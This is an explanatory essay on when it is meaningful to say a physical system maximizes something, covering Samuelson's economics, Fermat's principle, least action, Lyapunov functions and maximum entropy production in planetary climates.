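# When is it legitimate to say that a physical system maximizes something?

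## What the word "maximizes" claims, and why the claim can be empty

An optimization problem asks which member of a set gives some function its largest or smallest value. Engineers and planners solve such problems to route lorries or size a bridge. Scientists also use the same mathematics to describe a system as though it had solved such a problem itself. Physicists derive the path of a light ray by looking for the quickest route. Some climate scientists have proposed that the atmosphere carries heat in whatever way produces entropy (roughly, a measure of how far energy has spread out) fastest. Some ecologists hold that ecosystems come to maximize the power flowing through them, microbiologists compute a bacterium's metabolism by assuming that it grows as fast as it can, and economists treat shoppers as maximizing their satisfaction. In machine learning, the question of what a system maximizes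 has become practical, because people who deploy an AI system want to know what goal, if any, its behaviour serves.

Some statements of the idea are sweeping. *Control and optimisation of irreversible processes in non-equilibrium systems* (2025) calls optimality "a universal principle in nature", on the grounds that optimization problems govern most fundamental theories of physics. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025), a paper on computer chips that exploit physical processes directly, states that physical systems "naturally perform optimization". Such claims can be true in several senses, and at least one is trivial, since any behaviour maximizes some function.

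### Objectives, alternatives and constraints

Carissimo and Korecki (2023), in *Limits of Optimization*, define optimization as choosing from a set M an object x such that f(x) ≥ f(m) for every m in M. The objective function f assigns a number to every possible state or behaviour of a system. M contains the alternatives, and constraints determine which alternatives count as possible. *A Data-Constrained Framework for Marine Biogeochemistry Modeling* (2026) writes constraints as equations and inequalities and calls the set of alternatives that satisfy them the feasible set. Minimizing f is the same as maximizing −f, so "maximize" can stand for both.

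Take an invented plant that can hold its leaves at one of seven angles and makes a different amount of sugar at each.

| Leaf position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar per day | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 6 |

The bottom row is the objective function and the seven positions are the alternatives. Position 6 is the global maximum because it yields the most sugar. Position 2 is a local maximum because it yields more than both of its neighbours, though far less than position 6. Suppose the stem is too stiff to bend past position 4. That constraint removes positions 5, 6 and 7, so position 2 becomes the global maximum, although the amount of sugar made there hasn't changed.

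A process that only takes small steps uphill may stop at a local maximum. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Samuelson (1970) remarked that a climber who follows the slope from an arbitrary starting place in Europe may not reach the highest point in the Alps. People who optimize deliberately often settle for less than the global optimum too, and according to the marine modelling work, they seldom search for it, for practical reasons.

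Partial optimization is behaviour that scores higher on an objective than chance would but below the attainable maximum. Suppose all seven positions are open and the plant holds its leaves at position 2. It makes 5 units out of a possible 9, or 56 per cent of the maximum. But a leaf that came to rest at random would make about 4.3 units on average, so position 2 is only 15 per cent of the way from chance to the maximum, and three of the seven positions score at least as well. The 56 per cent figure alone would therefore be a badly inflated measure of how much the plant optimizes.

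### How the claim becomes empty

A stone lies in a field. Let f be 1 for the exact place where it lies and 0 for everywhere else. The stone then maximizes f. It also maximizes the function that gives every place the value 7, as does everything else in the field, because no alternative scores higher. The recipe is general: watch what a system does, give that behaviour a 1 and every other behaviour a 0, and the system turns out to be a perfect maximizer. (Research on inferring rewards from behaviour has a theorem of a similar shape, by which any reward fits any behaviour given a suitable account of how the one leads to the other.)

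These statements are all true, but they exclude nothing. If the stone had been in the next field, the same recipe would have produced a different f and the same conclusion. An engineer avoids this problem by writing down the objective before solving for the answer. But *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) points out that the vast majority of systems that nobody constructed have no known objective function to rely on, and that even an organism's fundamental goal can remain elusive.

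According to Samuelson, utility theory in economics was close to becoming a "sterile tautology" before the mid-1930s. Economists insisted that people act to maximize their utility, meaning their satisfaction. When critics asked what utility was, the economists replied that people would presumably not have acted as they did unless doing so gave them the most satisfaction. Without utility, that argument reduces to the claim that people do what they do.

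*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, part of an online discussion of goal-directed behaviour, describes a robot that only twitches and two computer programs that predict it. One prints "twitch" over and over. The other models the whole world and picks the action with the highest expected utility, where the utility function assigns 1 to whatever the twitching brings about. The second program is much longer and predicts no better. On this view, a maximization claim is worth making when it is more accurate or shorter than a plain record of the behaviour.

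Samuelson's own cure was to ask what difference it makes to anything observable whether a system maximizes a function or not. His example is a firm that buys 99 different inputs. Someone who merely catalogued the firm's behaviour would need 99 separate demand functions, each depending on 99 prices. If the firm maximizes profit, and its revenue varies smoothly and with diminishing returns, all 99 follow from a single revenue function, and they have to fit together in a particular way. Write vᵢ for the amount of input i that the firm buys and pⱼ for the price of input j. Then

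∂vᵢ/∂pⱼ = ∂vⱼ/∂pᵢ

In words, the effect of the second input's price on purchases of the first equals the effect of the first input's price on purchases of the second. So if a rise in the price of fertilizer always leads the firm to buy more caviar, a rise in the price of caviar must lead it to buy more fertilizer. Samuelson had never seen anyone perform that experiment, and its result could prove him wrong, whereas the stone's function has no consequence that could be tested in this way.

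He also acknowledged that the approach has limits. In one of his best-known models, which describes boom and slump, rising output spurs investment, and investment raises output in turn. He said this model can "in no useful sense be related to a maximum problem". The word "useful" matters because any model can be related to a maximum problem in some trivial way.

### Four strengths of claim

Claims that a system maximizes something can differ greatly in strength. This report sorts them into four kinds to compare its cases, but this classification is not standard in any of the fields concerned.

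The weakest claim, a *description*, is that the behaviour coincides with an extremum (a maximum or minimum) of some function. For example, a marble lying at the bottom of a bowl is at the lowest point it could occupy.

A *prediction* goes further, because it uses the extremum to work out behaviour that nobody has yet observed. *Optimization principles, revisited* (Bialek 2026) retells an example from Horace Barlow's work on insect eyes in the 1950s. A compound eye is an array of small lenses, each looking in a slightly different direction. On a head of radius R, lenses of width d point in directions about d/R apart, so smaller lenses give a finer picture. But a lens also blurs light of wavelength λ over an angle of about λ/d, so smaller lenses blur more. The picture is sharpest where the two effects are about equal, at d ≈ √(λR). Barlow measured insects of many species in a Cambridge museum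 and found that lens width does grow with the square root of head size. The rule should fail in dim light, where a larger lens catches more light, and in fast flight, where motion blurs the picture anyway, so it should hold best for big, slow insects in bright sun. Bialek reports that this is broadly correct.

A *tendency* means that the system moves towards the extremum from many starting points and after being disturbed, as the marble does when someone flicks it up the side of the bowl.

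The strongest claim is that the extremum is a *goal*, meaning that the system was selected or built for it, or represents it and acts on that representation. A chess program meets both conditions, since programmers built it to win and it compares positions by a score before it moves. People disagree about how simple a system can be and still have goals. Tugby, in *Teleology*, a philosophical survey of purposes in nature, counts people as goal-directed systems, arguably house plants and thermostats too, and perhaps even the water cycle. Samuelson was not tempted to credit a falling apple with "consciously deliberative minimizing", however well a minimum principle describes its fall. For AI systems, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds technical and conceptual problems both in inferring goals from behaviour and in probing a model's internal states for them.

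Evidence for one strength of claim does not automatically support the next. The marble has a tendency without a goal, and a beginner at chess has the goal of winning but very little tendency to win. People can also use "maximizes" without claiming anything about the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three forms of adaptationism, the outlook in biology that puts natural selection first. Only one is a view about how organisms are; the others concern how to do science and what is worth studying. A biologist may therefore assume an optimum to find out what limits an animal, without believing that the animal has reached it.

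### Six questions for any case

The same questions apply to a ray of light, a bacterium and a language model.

1. What does the system maximize, over which alternatives and inside which boundary? A refrigerator cools its contents and warms the kitchen, so the answer changes with the line between system and surroundings. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), which treats the question of when a physical system counts as an agent, observes that one may first have to say how to pick a candidate system out of the world at all.
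2. Did anyone fix the objective before seeing the data, and does it beat its rivals? An insect's eye might serve sharpness or sensitivity to dim light. The two call for different lenses, so measurements can favour one over the other, provided that someone works out both.
3. Would chance have scored as well?
4. Does the system return after a disturbance?
5. Does it follow when someone moves the objective? The physics-based chips mentioned above settle into low-energy states much as a marble settles in a bowl, but an engineer encodes the problem in the energy function, and a different encoding makes the same chip settle on a different answer.
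6. What mechanism links the objective to the behaviour?

A system can come close to a maximum by chance. Bialek and his collaborators calculated how much information an array of light receptors captures about natural scenes. As far as they could tell, a regular lattice is always best, but randomly scattered receptors did only a few per cent worse over a wide range of conditions. Someone who found a real retina within a few per cent of the maximum and claimed that it maximizes information would therefore have shown almost nothing, because a random scatter also comes that close. Bialek concludes that it is not enough to identify a problem the organism solves, because the problem must also be hard to solve.

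The question about mechanism can be hard even when natural selection seems the obvious answer. Our eyes can register single photons, but the receptor cells that do this are among the most metabolically active in the body. Bialek points out that biologists might estimate how much energy these cells use and still have no idea how to compare it with the benefit of seeing better at night, so it is unclear what evolutionary theory predicts here.

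### When a system falls short

These questions would be easier to settle if real systems sat exactly at their supposed maxima, but most do not. Bialek describes a neuron in the fly's brain that responds to movement across the whole visual field. From the time between two of its electrical pulses, an observer can tell a shift of 0.12 degrees from one of 0.24 degrees about 75 per cent of the time. For roughly the first 30 milliseconds of its response, the neuron performs within a factor of two of the limit set by the optics of the eye and the noise in its receptors, which is impressive but short of the maximum. Bialek took this as a reason to work out what an optimal fly would compute, though a sceptic could take it as refuting the claim that the fly maximizes performance.

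One of three possible explanations for a shortfall is that the scientist has the wrong objective. *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding* stresses that whether a neural code is optimal depends on the criteria. A code that does poorly by one measure may do very well by another.

A constraint may also be missing from the analysis. Orzack and Sober, in *Optimality models and the test of adaptationism*, give an example from genetics in which the fittest individuals are those that inherit two different versions of a gene. When two such individuals mate, on average only half of their offspring carry both versions, so the best trait can never spread to the whole population, however strongly selection favours it.

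The third possibility is a weak optimizer, which tends to improve performance but gets stuck or makes mistakes. If performance depends on thousands of adjustable parts, it may have an enormous number of local peaks, and small improvements may never lead to the highest. Bialek thinks this view is too pessimistic for at least some biological systems. In the examples he and his colleagues studied, many combinations of parts could vary widely with hardly any loss of performance. Where that holds, variation between individuals is poor evidence of weak optimization.

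Telling the three apart is difficult in practice. Researchers who found that animals' perceptual judgements deviate from the statistical ideal had attributed this to noise or to poor decoding of nerve signals. *Adaptive coding for dynamic sensory inference* proposes instead that encoding the signals uses energy, and that some deviations result from using a limited supply efficiently. On this account, an animal that seemed to optimize poorly is optimizing well under an extra constraint. The proposal has some content because it also implies that the speed of adaptation should be asymmetric, in ways that differ between coding schemes. Without a further consequence like this, an added constraint would only be the stone's objective function in a new form. *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation* raises the full problem by asking which target functions, constraints and learning rules would together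 reproduce every measured feature of a neural circuit. A great many combinations might do so if all three are free to vary.

Finding the invented plant's leaves at position 2 refutes the claim that it maximizes sugar exactly. If the claim allows for a shortfall, that observation no longer refutes it, and testing it requires interfering with the plant. Perhaps the plant loses five units' worth of water at each of positions 6 and 7. Position 2 is then best, and damp air should send the leaves to position 6. If a stiff stem is the obstacle, softening it should send them there, and damp air should make no difference. If the plant moves its leaves only in small steps that increase sugar, neither treatment will move them, but leaves bent to position 5 and released should go on to position 6 and stay there.

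## A thrown ball and a ray of light: the principle of least action

A straight stick standing in a pond looks bent because light changes direction at the surface of the water. In 1662 the French mathematician Pierre de Fermat explained the bend by supposing that light takes the quickest path between two points. If light travels more slowly in water than in air, the straight line from a lamp to a sunken coin isn't the quickest route. A path that covers a little more distance in air and a little less in water saves time.

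Suppose the ray makes an angle θ₁ with the vertical in air, where its speed is v₁, and an angle θ₂ in water, where its speed is v₂. Move the crossing point a small distance s towards the coin. The part in air now takes longer by about s·sin θ₁/v₁, and the part in water takes less time by about s·sin θ₂/v₂. At the quickest crossing the two changes cancel, so

sin θ₁/v₁ = sin θ₂/v₂

This is the law of refraction. Descartes had reached the same law by assuming that light goes faster in the denser medium, whereas Fermat's argument requires it to go slower. In 1850 Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air. This confirmed a prediction of the principle of least time, so the principle does more than describe how light bends.

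Claude Clerselier, who defended Descartes, objected that Fermat was attributing knowledge to nature, since a ray leaving the lamp would have to find out which path is quickest before travelling any of them. The wave theory of light removes this difficulty because it doesn't require anything to compare travel times. Light spreads out from the lamp and reaches the coin by many routes at once. Robinson and Treitel explain in *Fermat's principle* that wavelets arriving by neighbouring routes reinforce one another if those routes take almost exactly the same time, which produces the bright path. Wavelets arriving by other routes are out of step and tend to cancel.

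But reinforcement only requires the travel time to be *stationary*, even if the path isn't the quickest. This means that as a change to the path gets smaller, its effect on the travel time shrinks much faster. Height is stationary in the same sense wherever the ground is level, as at the bottom of a valley, the top of a hill, or a saddle point. The middle of a mountain pass is a saddle point because it is the highest point on the road across and the lowest point along the ridge.

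### A mirror that makes the path longest

A lamp and an eye are 6 metres apart, with a mirror 4 metres above the point midway between them. By symmetry, light can go from the lamp to the middle of the mirror and down to the eye, a distance of 5 + 5 = 10 metres. An imaginary path for comparison touches the mirror 2 metres to one side of the middle.

| Shape of mirror | Path by the middle | Path by a point 2 m to the side |
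|---|---|---|
| Flat | 10 m | 10.53 m |
| Ellipse with the lamp and eye at its foci | 10 m | 10 m |
| Circle of radius 4 m, centred midway between lamp and eye | 10 m | 9.69 m |

In the circular mirror, light takes the longest of these paths. Robinson and Treitel derive the general rule by comparing the mirror with an ellipse that touches it where the ray strikes and has the ends of the ray as its foci. The real path is longer than neighbouring reflections if the mirror curves more sharply than the ellipse, and shorter if it curves less sharply. The result therefore also depends on where the ray begins and ends. Moving the lamp and the eye halfway along the ray towards the circular mirror makes the real path the shortest, even though the light still strikes the same spot at the same angle. That path is 5 metres long, compared with 5.06 metres for one that touches the mirror 1 metre to the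 side.

"Longest" here means longest among paths made of two straight legs. Putting a kink in one of the legs makes the path longer still. For this reason Gray and Taylor (2007), in *When action is not least*, count it as an error when optics textbooks say that light's travel time can be a maximum, and they list a dozen books that do. Compared with all nearby paths, the ray in the circular mirror is at a saddle point. Tan, Ranasinghe and Edwards, in *On Principle of Fermat in refraction of light*, try to defend "least" by arguing that any smooth surface is flat at close range, and that a flat surface gives a minimum. However, the curvature determines whether the path is a minimum or a maximum, and treating the mirror as flat ignores it, so their argument shows only that the path is stationary.

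### The action of a thrown ball

Mechanics has a principle of the same form. The *action* S of a path is the kinetic energy K minus the potential energy U, added up over the duration of the path:

S = ∫ (K − U) dt

According to Hamilton's principle, the usual modern form of the principle of least action, the real motion makes the action S stationary compared with all nearby paths with the same starting and ending places and times.

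A 1-kilogram ball is thrown straight up and returns to the hand after 2 seconds. If we take gravity as 10 metres per second squared, the ball rises 5 metres. The table compares this real flight with imaginary flights of the same shape that also last 2 seconds but peak at other heights.

| Peak height (m) | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action (joule-seconds) | 0 | −32 | −33.3 | −32 | 0 |

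The real flight has the least action. A path that peaks 1 metre too high or too low has about 1.3 joule-seconds more, and one that is off by 10 centimetres has only 0.013 more. Making the error ten times smaller makes the excess action a hundred times smaller, as expected near a stationary point. Gray and Taylor show that for a ball in uniform gravity the action is a true minimum however long the flight lasts.

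To see what the principle requires in general, add a small deviation εη(t) to the real path x(t), where η is any smooth function that is zero at both ends. The action changes by

−ε ∫ (mẍ + U′) η dt + (ε²/2) ∫ (mη̇² − U″η²) dt + …

Here ẍ is the acceleration, η̇ is the rate at which the deviation changes, and U′ and U″ are the slope and curvature of the potential energy. The first integral is zero for every possible η only if mẍ = −U′ at each moment, which is Newton's law, because −U′ is the force. *Between Laws and Models*, a philosophical study of this branch of mechanics, accordingly treats Hamilton's principle as necessary and sufficient for the ordinary equations of motion in the systems it covers.

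The ball's motion therefore doesn't depend on where it will land. Its acceleration depends on the force at its current position, and the end of the path enters the calculation only because the physicist supplies it. If a gust of wind knocks the ball aside, the ball then follows a new path of stationary action to wherever it now lands, and nothing brings it back to the old one. So the principle can be used to describe and predict the ball's path, but it doesn't show that the ball tends toward a particular path.

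The set of alternatives is also peculiar because it includes paths the ball could not take. A plant might hold its leaves at several angles, but no ball in this gravity could peak at 10 metres and be back within 2 seconds. *Between Laws and Models* says that almost all the paths in the comparison violate the conservation of energy. The objective is not unique either. Adding the rate of change of any function of position to K − U changes the total for every path between the two fixed ends by the same amount. The same path remains stationary, so no experiment on the ball's motion could tell which of these functions it "really" minimizes.

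### A weight on a spring

With a spring in place of gravity, even the word "least" fails. Let a weight of mass m oscillate with period T₀, and write ω = 2π/T₀. Its potential energy is ½mω²x². Follow the motion for a time T, and compare the real path with one that deviates from it by a·sin(πt/T), a single hump that is zero at both ends. The second integral above, known as the second variation, gives

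S(deviating) − S(real) = (m/2) ∫₀ᵀ [(aπ/T)² cos²(πt/T) − ω²a² sin²(πt/T)] dt

Both cos² and sin² average one half over the hump, so the difference is

(m a² T/4) [(π/T)² − ω²]

For a spring this result is exact, since all the higher terms are zero. The first term in the bracket comes from the extra kinetic energy of the deviation and the second from its potential energy. When T is less than half a period, the first term is larger and the real path has less action than the deviating one. The two terms are equal when T is exactly half a period. When T is longer, the bracket is negative and the deviating path has less action.

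Suppose a 1-kilogram weight oscillates with a period of 2 seconds, and a second path deviates from its real path in a single hump of 10 centimetres. Over 0.5 seconds, the deviating path has 0.037 joule-seconds more action than the real path. Over 1 second, their actions are equal, and over 1.5 seconds the deviating path has 0.021 joule-seconds less. But a deviation with two humps over the same 1.5 seconds, a·sin(2πt/T), where a is 10 centimetres and T is the duration, has 0.029 joule-seconds more action than the real path. Over 1.5 seconds, the real path is therefore a saddle point of the action, because some deviations lower the action and others raise it.

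The action is never at a maximum. A deviation with n humps replaces π/T by nπ/T in the formula, and the bracket is positive for large enough n. Gray and Taylor give a general argument that goes back to Carl Jacobi in the nineteenth century: adding small, rapid wiggles to any path raises the kinetic energy but hardly changes the potential energy, so the action increases. Lagrange, one of the founders of the subject, mistakenly wrote that the action could be a maximum. Gray and Taylor found the same mistake in about two dozen texts and admit to having made it themselves.

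The action of an oscillation can fail to be least for the same reason that an arc on a globe can fail to be the shortest route. An arc from the north pole along a meridian is the shortest route to any point before the south pole. All the meridians meet again at the south pole, and an arc that continues past it can be shortened by shifting it to one side. Similarly, all oscillations that leave one point at the same moment meet again every half-period. Each time the motion passes such a meeting, it gains one more independent deviation that lowers the action, so after ten and a quarter periods there are twenty.

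The weight obeys the same equation before and after the half-period, and whether its action is least depends on how long a stretch of the motion someone decides to analyse. But a path of any length is real exactly when all its sufficiently short segments have least action, as Gray and Taylor note, and this is again a condition on what happens from moment to moment.

### Does the principle explain anything?

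If Hamilton's principle and Newton's law are equivalent, it is unclear whether the principle explains motion or only redescribes it. Leibniz held that every fact has two explanations, one by efficient causes (what brings it about) and one by final causes (what purpose it serves). *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) says that Maupertuis, who announced the principle of least action in the eighteenth century, adopted Leibniz's theological arguments for harmony between the two kinds of explanation.

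Most later physicists dropped the theology. *Metaphysics of the Principle of Least Action* (Terekhovich, 2015) describes the view that replaced it. D'Alembert and Lagrange denied that nature is thrifty. Ernst Mach thought that variational principles only restate Newton's laws, and Max Born thought they express our own wish for economy of thought. Wolfgang Yourgrau and Stanley Mandelstam considered them closer to derived theorems than to fundamental laws.

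On the other side, Karim Thébault and Benjamin Smart point out that the derivation runs both ways, so equivalence alone is no reason to consider the equations of motion more fundamental. Joel Katzav argues that deducing a statement isn't the same as explaining it. The height of a flagpole can be deduced from the length of its shadow and the position of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Richard Feynman stated the law of gravitation in three equivalent forms, one of them a minimum principle, and remarked that they are very different psychologically to someone trying to guess new laws.

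The principle's defenders find their best evidence in quantum mechanics. In Feynman's formulation, every possible path makes a contribution of the same size, with a phase set by the path's action. For an object as large as a ball, only paths close to one of stationary action reinforce one another, much as the light waves do. This explains why the action of a real path is stationary. Terekhovich argues that the paths not taken also have a kind of reality, whereas physicists generally treat them as tools of calculation. But the quantum account does not support the idea that nature minimizes action, because paths near a saddle point reinforce one another just as those near a minimum do. Neither the principle's defenders nor their critics need to assume that the ball prefers one path to another.

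### Settling into a valley

A ball rolling in a frictionless bowl passes the lowest point again and again without stopping there. Its path has stationary action throughout. Friction changes the behaviour completely. Let the friction be a force −cv, where v is the ball's speed along its track and c is a positive constant. The ball's energy is E = ½mv² + U, and

dE/dt = v (m dv/dt + U′) = −cv²

The right-hand side is never positive, so E can only fall or, for an instant at a turning point, stay level. It goes on falling until the ball lies still at the bottom. Mathematicians call E a *Lyapunov function*, after Aleksandr Lyapunov: a quantity that depends on the present state of a system, never increases as the system moves, and is lowest at the state where it comes to rest. (If the landscape has several valleys, the ball may come to rest in a shallow one.)

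A Lyapunov function changes in one direction over time, whereas the action is a single number for a complete path and so cannot change over time. A Lyapunov function also describes how a system responds to a disturbance. If someone pushes the ball up the side of the bowl, E rises, then falls again as the ball returns. Gray and Taylor describe a rubber band stretched between two points on a slippery sphere. The band lies along a great circle and, if it spans less than half the circle, snaps back when someone pulls it aside. A puck sliding over the same sphere without friction also follows a great circle, but a nudge sends it onto a different one, where it stays. Unlike the band, the puck therefore has no tendency to return to its original path.

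Heat flow is another example. Suppose two metal blocks, one at 300 kelvin and the other at 400, are in contact inside an insulating box. Each needs 1,000 joules to warm by one degree. Heat flows until both are at 350 kelvin, which raises their total entropy by about 20.6 joules per kelvin. No other division of the same energy between them has a higher entropy. If someone uses a heat pump to bring them to 340 and 360, the entropy falls by 0.8, and the blocks return to 350 once left alone. They reach the same final state from any other starting temperatures with the same total energy. A gas spreading through a sealed container behaves similarly, apart from fluctuations far too small to notice. In both cases, entropy with its sign reversed is the Lyapunov function.

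These are tendencies in the full sense, and some definitions of optimization are based on this kind of return from many starting points. But they are not evidence of a goal, because nobody selected the blocks for reaching 350 kelvin and neither block contains anything that represents that temperature.

Whether the claim is true also depends on what counts as the system. A kilogram of water that freezes at 273 kelvin in a freezer at 263 kelvin releases 334,000 joules. The water's own entropy falls by about 1,220 joules per kelvin, so "water maximizes its entropy" is false. The surroundings gain about 1,270 joules per kelvin, so the total entropy of the water and surroundings rises.

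Results like these have encouraged a bolder proposal about systems continually driven from outside, such as an atmosphere heated by the sun. The proposal, called maximum entropy production, is that these systems create entropy as fast as their constraints allow. Martyushev (2007), in *Do Nonequilibrium Processes Have Features in Common?*, presents it as a return to Fermat's thought that nature takes the easiest paths, and finds it elegant that equilibrium physics already rests on maximizing entropy. Fermat's principle is a poor precedent, because light doesn't always take the quickest path and doesn't settle towards one. The analogy with equilibrium is closer, but the blocks reach their maximum because the box isolates them. David Lyon, in a comment reproduced on nLab, an online wiki for mathematics and physics, accepts a simple principle of this sort for systems relaxing after a small disturbance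 from equilibrium, but denies that it extends to systems with large flows running through them.

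## The atmosphere's heat transport: maximum entropy production

The tropics absorb more energy from sunlight than they radiate to space, and the polar regions absorb less than they radiate. Winds and ocean currents carry the surplus towards the poles. If they carried none of it, the tropics would be much hotter and the poles much colder. Conservation of energy doesn't determine how much they carry, so climate modellers either compute the motions of air and water or use formulas fitted to measurements.

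In 1975 the atmospheric physicist Garth Paltridge proposed a way round the problem. *The climate system and the second law of thermodynamics* (Singh and O'Neill, 2021) describes his model, which divided the Earth into ten boxes from pole to pole. Each box had four unknowns: its cloud cover, its surface temperature, the heat rising from its surface and the heat arriving from its neighbours. Many solutions satisfied the energy balances. More or less by trial and error, Paltridge found that choosing the one with the lowest net import of entropy from space gave a realistic climate. Rodgers, a critic of the model, pointed out in 1976 that this is also the solution that produces entropy fastest, because a steady climate's total entropy is constant and it must therefore export as much entropy as it produces. The rule became known as maximum entropy production, or MEP.

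In 1978 Paltridge extended the model to a map of the globe with 380 heat flows between boxes, and it matched the observed pattern of temperature and cloud surprisingly well. Another critic, Mobbs, thought much of this success came from the map of the Earth's reflectivity that the model used as an input.

### A planet with two boxes

A model with two boxes shows how the rule works. For the Earth, *The Lucky Engine* (Lorenz 2025) uses a warm box at low latitudes that absorbs 300 watts per square metre of sunlight and a cold box of equal area that absorbs 170. Each box radiates to space in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, with no greenhouse effect. If J watts per square metre flow from the warm box to the cold one, the warm box radiates 300 − J and the cold one 170 + J. At J = 65 both radiate 235 and have the same temperature. Any larger flow would make the poles hotter than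 the tropics.

The flow removes entropy J/T_h from the warm box, at temperature T_h, and adds J/T_c to the cold one, at temperature T_c. With ΔT for the difference between the two temperatures, entropy production is

J(1/T_c − 1/T_h) = JΔT/(T_h T_c)

| Heat flow J (W/m²) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 32.5 | 45 | 55 | 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature difference ΔT (K) | 35.7 | 30.1 | 24.5 | 17.6 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 0 |
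| Entropy production (mW/K per m²) | 0 | 4.7 | 7.7 | 8.9 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 0 |

Heat transport produces no entropy when the flow is zero or when it is at its largest, where no temperature difference remains. Entropy production is greatest between these extremes, at almost exactly half the largest flow.

The result hardly depends on the details. The radiation balance makes ΔT a decreasing function of the flow, ΔT = f(J), and the product T_h T_c changes by only about 2 per cent over the whole range, so maximizing entropy production is nearly the same as maximizing JΔT. If f is a straight line,

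JΔT = J ΔT_max (1 − J/J_max)

The slope of this expression is zero at J = J_max/2, where ΔT = ΔT_max/2. MEP therefore predicts that, on any planet that fits this simple model, the heat flow and the temperature difference are each half their largest possible values. The calculation uses the sunlight and the radiation law, but no information about winds, oceans or the length of the day.

### Predicting 30 kelvin and observing 20

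The oceanographer Jonas Nycander assessed the prediction for the Earth when he refereed a paper by Axel Kleidon, one of the principle's main advocates. According to his *Review of the revised version of "Working at the limit"*, radiation alone would produce a temperature difference of about 60 kelvin between low and high latitudes, so MEP predicts 30. The observed difference is 20. Nycander did not find this impressive, because the answer had to lie between 0 and 60 however much heat the atmosphere carried.

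A random guess between 0 and 60 kelvin, with every value equally likely, would have a one-in-three chance of falling within 10 kelvin of the observed value, which is as close as MEP comes.

Scoring the Earth by its entropy production makes the result look better than it is. In the linear model, a temperature difference of 20 kelvin out of a possible 60 gives a heat flow of two thirds of its maximum and an entropy production of 4 × ⅓ × ⅔, or 89 per cent, of its maximum. But the curve is flat near the top, and planets with temperature differences drawn at random from the range would average 67 per cent. One in three would score at least as high as the Earth. The Earth is two thirds of the way from that average to the maximum, so it might be a partial optimizer, but we can't distinguish that from chance with only one planet.

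### Titan and Mars

Tests on other planets and moons revived interest in MEP around 2000. Titan, Saturn's largest moon, is small, turns slowly and has a denser atmosphere than the Earth, all of which suggest that its winds should even out temperatures very effectively. Lorenz, Lunine and colleagues (2000), in *Latitudinal Temperature Contrasts on Titan and the Principle of Maximum Entropy Production*, noted that on this reasoning temperatures at high and low latitudes should differ by around 0.01 kelvin. Infrared measurements by Voyager 1 suggest a difference of about 3 kelvin.

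A year later, Lorenz, Lunine and colleagues (2001), in *Titan, Mars and Earth*, applied a two-box model to all three worlds. The general assumption that heat transport is proportional to atmospheric pressure failed by orders of magnitude for Mars and Titan. Maximizing entropy production accounted for the heat flows, which varied by about two orders of magnitude.

Agreement on three worlds is better evidence than agreement on the Earth alone. But the Earth's climate had already suggested the rule, so only Mars and Titan are new tests. If each had a one-in-three chance of falling as close to the prediction as the Earth does, both would do so by luck about one time in nine. The success on Mars is doubtful, because models with the very weak heat transport expected of its thin air also reproduce most of its climate, except that the winter poles come out too cold. Modellers correct this by holding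 the poles at about 150 kelvin, the temperature at which carbon dioxide freezes there, and astronomers can see the frost forming. On Titan the prediction was much more accurate than its rival, but any guess near the middle of the possible range would have been too.

Rodgers argued in the 1970s that a model with so little physics in it should work on any planet, but would plainly fail on some. The simplest case is an airless planet, where no wind carries heat, so the temperature difference is as large as radiation allows. The formula still gives half that difference.

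### The missing rotation rate

Nycander's main objection is that the two-box calculation uses only half of the relevant physics. The radiation balance gives ΔT = f(J), which describes how the flow affects the temperature difference. A second relation, J = g(ΔT), describes how the temperature difference drives the flow. The actual climate is where the two curves cross. MEP replaces the second relation with a maximization, so anything that changes g but not f changes the climate without changing the prediction.

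The rotation rate is his chief example. Suppose that the flow is simply proportional to the temperature difference, J = kΔT, and that f is a straight line. Then

ΔT = ΔT_max/(1 + r), where r = kΔT_max/J_max

If the maximum temperature difference is 60 kelvin, the observed difference of 20 kelvin corresponds to r = 2. If a different rotation rate halved k, the difference would rise to 30 kelvin, and if k halved again, it would rise to 40. MEP gives 30 kelvin in every case. The planet would therefore pass through the MEP value as k fell, and nothing would keep it there.

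Richard Goody made a related complaint when he re-examined the principle in 2007. As Singh and O'Neill summarize it, MEP accounts for the conservation of mass and energy but ignores other external facts, such as a planet's size and rotation rate, which demonstrably affect its winds.

Jupp and Cox, in *MEP and planetary climates*, asked how the two-box calculation could have worked without these facts. They added a simple wind to it, with air rising in the warm region and sinking in the cold one. The temperature difference drives a wind along the surface, the planet's rotation deflects it, and friction with the ground slows it. A drag coefficient sets the strength of the friction. Jupp and Cox left it free and looked for the value that maximizes entropy production.

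Their solution depends on the rotation rate and on what they call advective capability, roughly the most heat that the atmosphere could carry by moving, compared with what radiation carries away. If this capability exceeds a critical value, which also depends on rotation, at least one amount of drag, and usually two, will bring the planet exactly to the half-way point of the simpler model. The Earth, Mars, Titan and Venus all exceed their critical values. A planet below its critical value cannot reach the half-way point, and its entropy production is greatest when its atmosphere carries as much heat as it can, an amount that depends on the rotation. Jupp and Cox thought that some planets around other stars might be below their critical values.

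So the result does not depend on the rotation rate, because a change in drag can compensate for a change in rotation. Whether that vindicates MEP depends on whether drag is free to adjust. Jupp and Cox describe a test by Kleidon and colleagues, who used a full numerical climate model and varied the von Kármán constant, a number near 0.41 in the formula for surface drag. They concluded that the Earth's observed drag corresponds to a state of maximum entropy production. But drag depends on the roughness of the surface and on how much of it is land, and Singh and O'Neill consider it implausible that atmospheric motions determine either. If the ground fixes the drag, changing the rotation rate changes the heat flow, and the atmosphere cannot adjust the drag to return to the maximum.

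Heat also moves upwards, and meteorologists have an established account of g for this case. Warm air near the ground stays put if the temperature falls only gradually with height. If it falls more steeply than a certain threshold, the air becomes unstable, overturns and carries heat up very rapidly. The temperature drop therefore settles close to the threshold if radiation alone would produce a larger drop. As a made-up example, suppose that radiation would give a drop of 60 kelvin over some height and that air overturns at 45. The actual drop will be close to 45, but MEP gives 30. If moister air overturned at 35, the drop would be close to 35, but MEP would still give 30. Nycander pointed out that a rival to this established theory would have to predict better than it does, not just agree roughly with observation.

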